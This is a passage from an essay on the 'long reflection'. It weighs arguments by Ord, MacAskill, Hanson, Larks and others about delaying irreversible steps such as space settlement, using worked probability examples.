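Waiting is the better choice even if people learn very little. If the only loss from a 10,000-year delay were the galaxies that passed out of reach, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of choosing correctly by slightly more than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

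The argument depends on the step being irreversible. Suppose people would eventually learn the answer for certain and could then switch plans with a loss of 2. If we ignore what the wrong plan loses before the switch, starting now would be worth 100 − 0.4 × 2, or 99.2, which is slightly better than waiting. If switching meant a loss of 10, starting now would be worth only 96. A civilisation should therefore try things it can undo with little loss and wait before doing things it can't.

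Lukas Gloor, in a passage that MichaelA quotes, objects that people often exaggerate option value when they argue that humanity should prevent extinction now and leave moral questions to its wiser descendants. If careful and compassionate people end up in charge, they will avoid most of the terrible futures anyway. The worst futures are likely to come about when such people are not in charge, and then nobody uses the option.

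In the example, waiting is worth 79.2 only if humanity can still choose afterwards and acts on what it has learned. If humanity otherwise ends up with nothing, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting both conditions is above 60/79.2, or about 76%. Most objections to the long reflection are reasons to think that this chance would be lower, or that people would learn less than the example assumes.

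### Whether it would need a world government

Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require an authority to interfere in ordinary life much more than preventing a catastrophe such as nuclear war or a pandemic would. People constantly make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes so broad that reversing them would take enormous resources, even if it were possible in principle. Hanson thinks an authority with that much control would deserve the name "world government".

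Ord calls this a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning every new technology or choice until the reflection ends. In *The Precipice* he guesses that the best way to achieve security is the smallest set of binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. In the EA Forum thread, a commenter suggests allowing changes that would be very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another replies that if a change counts as reversible no matter how hard it is to undo, perhaps only extinction is irreversible.

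Ord's reply answers much of Hanson's objection, because a ban on a few named acts is much less intrusive than a ban on social change. But such a ban would miss gradual changes, such as millions of parents each choosing a few genes for their children. Together they could eventually change human nature as much as a deliberate programme would, without anyone taking a radical step. Extending the ban to cover these choices would require the kind of intrusive government Hanson objected to. Enforcement would also be uneven, because inspectors could presumably notice preparations to leave the solar system but would have much more trouble finding someone who was creating new minds on a computer.

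*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) objects that the period before the reflection may involve the kinds of decisions that the reflection is supposed to examine. Removing the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a global government, and MacAskill suggests that people may have enhanced their own intelligence before they reflect. The EA Forum entry reports a stronger argument, that it makes no sense to treat safety and keeping options open as separate stages because the two constantly conflict.

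Dai similarly worries that people's own flaws could lead them to end the process early or take a wrong turn they can't reverse, and so thinks humanity will be secure only once the self-correction is largely complete. Ord accepts that removing every trap before reflecting is a simplification, but he still thinks people should deal with the current dangers first. That seems right for dangers that could kill everyone this century, but it is a weaker defence of irreversible measures such as a permanent world government. This is why safety measures that expire matter so much to the second stage.

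### How waiting could change what people want

Hanson also argues that a long pause would change the values it was meant to examine. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. A commenter in the thread replies that most of human history was static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, so people may be well suited to such a world. This makes Hanson's worry more serious, because people who adapt easily to stability may stop wanting to leave it, whether or not they have good reasons to stay.

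Larks (2022) argues in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that a static society might also reason badly. In war, trade and engineering, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. Without such pressure, ideas may spread because they are enjoyable to believe or useful for attacking opponents. If the economy stopped growing, one group could gain only if another lost, and people would use moral arguments to fight over resources. Larks gives the example of Japan, which closed itself off for over two centuries and, as far as Larks knows, made no great advance as a result.

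Larks admits that a long reflection would not necessarily forbid economic growth, but expects that a ban on leaving the solar system would eventually limit it. The Sun radiates so much energy that growth could continue for a very long time before reaching that limit. The loss of competition is harder to dismiss. MacAskill hopes that migration would reveal the better societies, but this may not solve the problem, because he also suggests that the world may have to limit each country's population to stop any one country from dominating the others. Once the most attractive countries were full, migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

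A commenter on Larks's post argues that many people devote themselves to others because the state of the world horrifies them. If humanity had already solved its most urgent problems, people who formed their values during the reflection might care about quite different things. The commenter doesn't say whether this would be good or bad, and it seems hard to judge, since people would be using the values that the change had given them.

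Ord is optimistic because people have made so much moral progress over the past three thousand years, often when only a tiny number were free to think about it. A commenter on Dai's post doubts that this progress will continue by itself. The commenter says that machines made slavery less useful and publicity made kindness more rewarding, while the treatment of farm animals shows how little people themselves have changed. If that is even partly right, moral progress depends on material progress, and a society that paused material progress might lose moral progress too.

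### Whether people would agree

MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the same moral view, and says he would begin to doubt that there is a correct one if they didn't. Stocker expects them to keep disagreeing. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some good ways of life are incompatible. Athens gave many of its citizens a say in politics, while Sparta demanded military service and discipline. More thought wouldn't necessarily show which way of life is better.

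People could also disagree because they had reflected differently. Another commenter on Dai's post points out that everything a person learns affects how they see what they learn next, so reading the same books in a different order might lead them to different conclusions. People also have moral experience only of lives like their own. A student who is certain they want to be a doctor may train for ten years and then discover in the first month of the job that they hate it.

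Complete agreement may not be necessary. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how far groups with very different moral views could get by trading and compromising. In the Forethought essay it introduces, *Convergence and Compromise*, they judge that partial agreement combined with such deals is the more likely way to reach an excellent future. MacAskill described a simple deal in 2018, in which everyone gets an equal share of the universe and can trade it. He guessed that each person would get a thousand galaxies, but Ord calculates that humanity could still affect 20 billion, which would be two each for ten billion people.

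In the example of the two plans, if 80% of people came to support the right one and everyone received an equal share, humanity would achieve 80% of what was possible. That is as good on average as an 80% chance that everybody chooses correctly, and much less risky. But an agreement to share equally would work only if people could enforce it across enormous distances and no group used its share to do something terrible.

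### The temptation to leave first

A reflection could also end because somebody refuses to wait. Stocker argues that if being first to explore the galaxy is valuable enough, a selfish group will set off early. Others will foresee this and expect the reflection to fail, which gives them less reason to keep waiting. About 500 generations would also have to wait, and most of them would never see what they were waiting for.

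Suppose a thousand groups are able to leave, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of doing so. A group would leave about once every thousand years, and the chance that nobody left for 10,000 years would be 0.005%. Raising that chance to 76% would require each group's chance of leaving to be roughly 1 in 350,000 per century. Goodwill alone is very unlikely to achieve that, so a period of reflection lasting millennia needs some power able to stop a launch.

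A group's early departure might do less harm if the group had already accepted limits on what it could claim. Groups would have less reason to hurry if they knew that leaving early would win them only the share they would receive anyway. But a group that left at close to the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch, so the limits would have to work before the launch.

Stocker considers getting around the problem by making the reflection very short. By one estimate, all human thinking to date amounts to about 10³⁶ computer operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. *For A Deep Reflection* more modestly suggests that AI could eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they otherwise would in a thousand.

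Rivals are much more likely to wait for a few years than for 10,000. But if the AI that makes the shorter wait possible is superintelligent, humanity would already have taken one of the steps Ord wants to postpone. He says he pictured this reflection before superintelligence, because humanity doesn't have to accept the risk of creating it. Computing power also can't replace all experience. A simulation might show how a new kind of society would develop, but only if its designers already understood people well enough to model them.

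### How a slow stage could become a permanent halt

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a reflection that never ended could cause the disaster that the first stage had avoided. This might happen, for example, if a stable global regime blocked further technological change. He adds that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

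Hanson thinks this could happen through an ordinary voting rule. If leaving the static world requires a strong consensus, any small group that likes it can veto leaving, and the regime may go on forever. In the thread, he says he would prefer the future he described in his book *The Age of Em*, where copies of human minds run on computers, to an eternal reflection, even with no constraints on it. Stocker asks why people who really could work together on philosophy for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

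A small chance of getting stuck adds up over time, like any other hazard. If it is 1% per century, humanity has only a 37% chance of still being free to move on after 10,000 years. For this chance to stay above the 76% in the earlier example, the hazard has to be below about 0.3% per century. For a million-year reflection it has to be below about 0.003%, but for a 300-year one, about 9% would be low enough. The danger of never starting again is a much better reason to keep the reflection short than the loss of galaxies.

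The rules for ending the slow period matter too. If 20 groups of countries vote on a safe and worthwhile step, and each has a 95% chance of recognising it as such, a unanimous vote would pass it only 36% of the time. A two-thirds vote would almost always pass it. The lower threshold would still block most mistakes. If each group has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a bad step, the chance that at least two thirds of them do is about 1 in 4,000. These figures assume that the groups judge independently, but a long period of shared stability could make them all too cautious together. Preserving very different societies would help prevent this.

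As another safeguard, Ord's approach would have people consider each step separately, so they would never need to agree that the whole reflection was over. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes Ord's proposal for a strict risk budget that covers humanity's entire future. Even a budget of 1% would leave room for a great deal of change, since people could take about 870 steps, each at the 1 in 87,000 risk that Binder's rule allows a safe civilisation.

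A civilisation might also decide, after careful thought, never to expand. This would be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if it meant never reaching technological maturity. Belfield points out that Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential, and leaves the decision about what to do with that potential to the long reflection. On Ord's definition, choosing not to expand need not be a catastrophe as long as later generations can change their minds. This seems the better test, because a halt then counts as a catastrophe if nobody can end it, but not if people keep choosing it.

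### Less demanding alternatives

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) now presents the long reflection as one version of a broader idea he calls "viatopia", a society that is on course for a nearly ideal future without yet knowing what that future is. Similarly, lost travellers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to go. He contrasts aiming for viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one by one.

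He thinks that such a society would probably need material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. It should also keep many futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. He stresses that the list is provisional. Unlike the long reflection as Ord pictured it, viatopia is meant to guide people through the arrival of superintelligence, so it doesn't require everyone to postpone that arrival.

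Viatopia is easier to accept than a 10,000-year pause, but it gives less guidance. MacAskill complains that protopianism doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom. His own list for viatopia includes both abundance and low risk, but he doesn't say how much of one to give up for the other.

One commenter thinks markets could do most of what is needed for a good outcome, if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Another replies that an efficient market can leave one person with everything and eight billion in misery, so a good outcome might depend on an enormous redistribution of wealth. This would be hard for governments, though they already have some experience of taxing and redistributing.

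Larks would go further and have people reflect while the economy grows and humanity settles space. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* also favours this, partly because errors build up in long chains of reasoning unless people test them against experience. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions.

| Approach | What waits | What institutions have to do | Main danger |
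|---|---|---|---|
| The static world Hanson criticises | Any change that would be very costly to reverse | Control technology and social change everywhere for centuries | It never ends |
| Ord's long reflection | A few radical steps | Judge each step and stop anyone who takes one early | Somebody breaks out, or gradual change escapes notice |
| AI-assisted reflection | Large-scale settlement, perhaps for a few years | Make AI trustworthy on moral questions and restrain rivals briefly | Everyone adopts the AI's mistakes |
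| Viatopia | Whatever would close off too many futures | Keep risk low, power divided and debate open | Its aims conflict, and nobody knows which should come first |
| Reflection alongside expansion | Nothing | Keep competition peaceful | Moral errors spread too far to correct |

The last approach requires the least of institutions, but it assumes people could correct expansion later. Settlers 1,000 light years away would hear about a moral discovery on Earth 1,000 years late, and nobody on Earth could make them change course. This problem hardly exists within the solar system, since light takes only about four hours to reach Neptune. People could settle the planets, test new ways of living there and keep the economy growing for a long time before deciding whether to leave for other stars.
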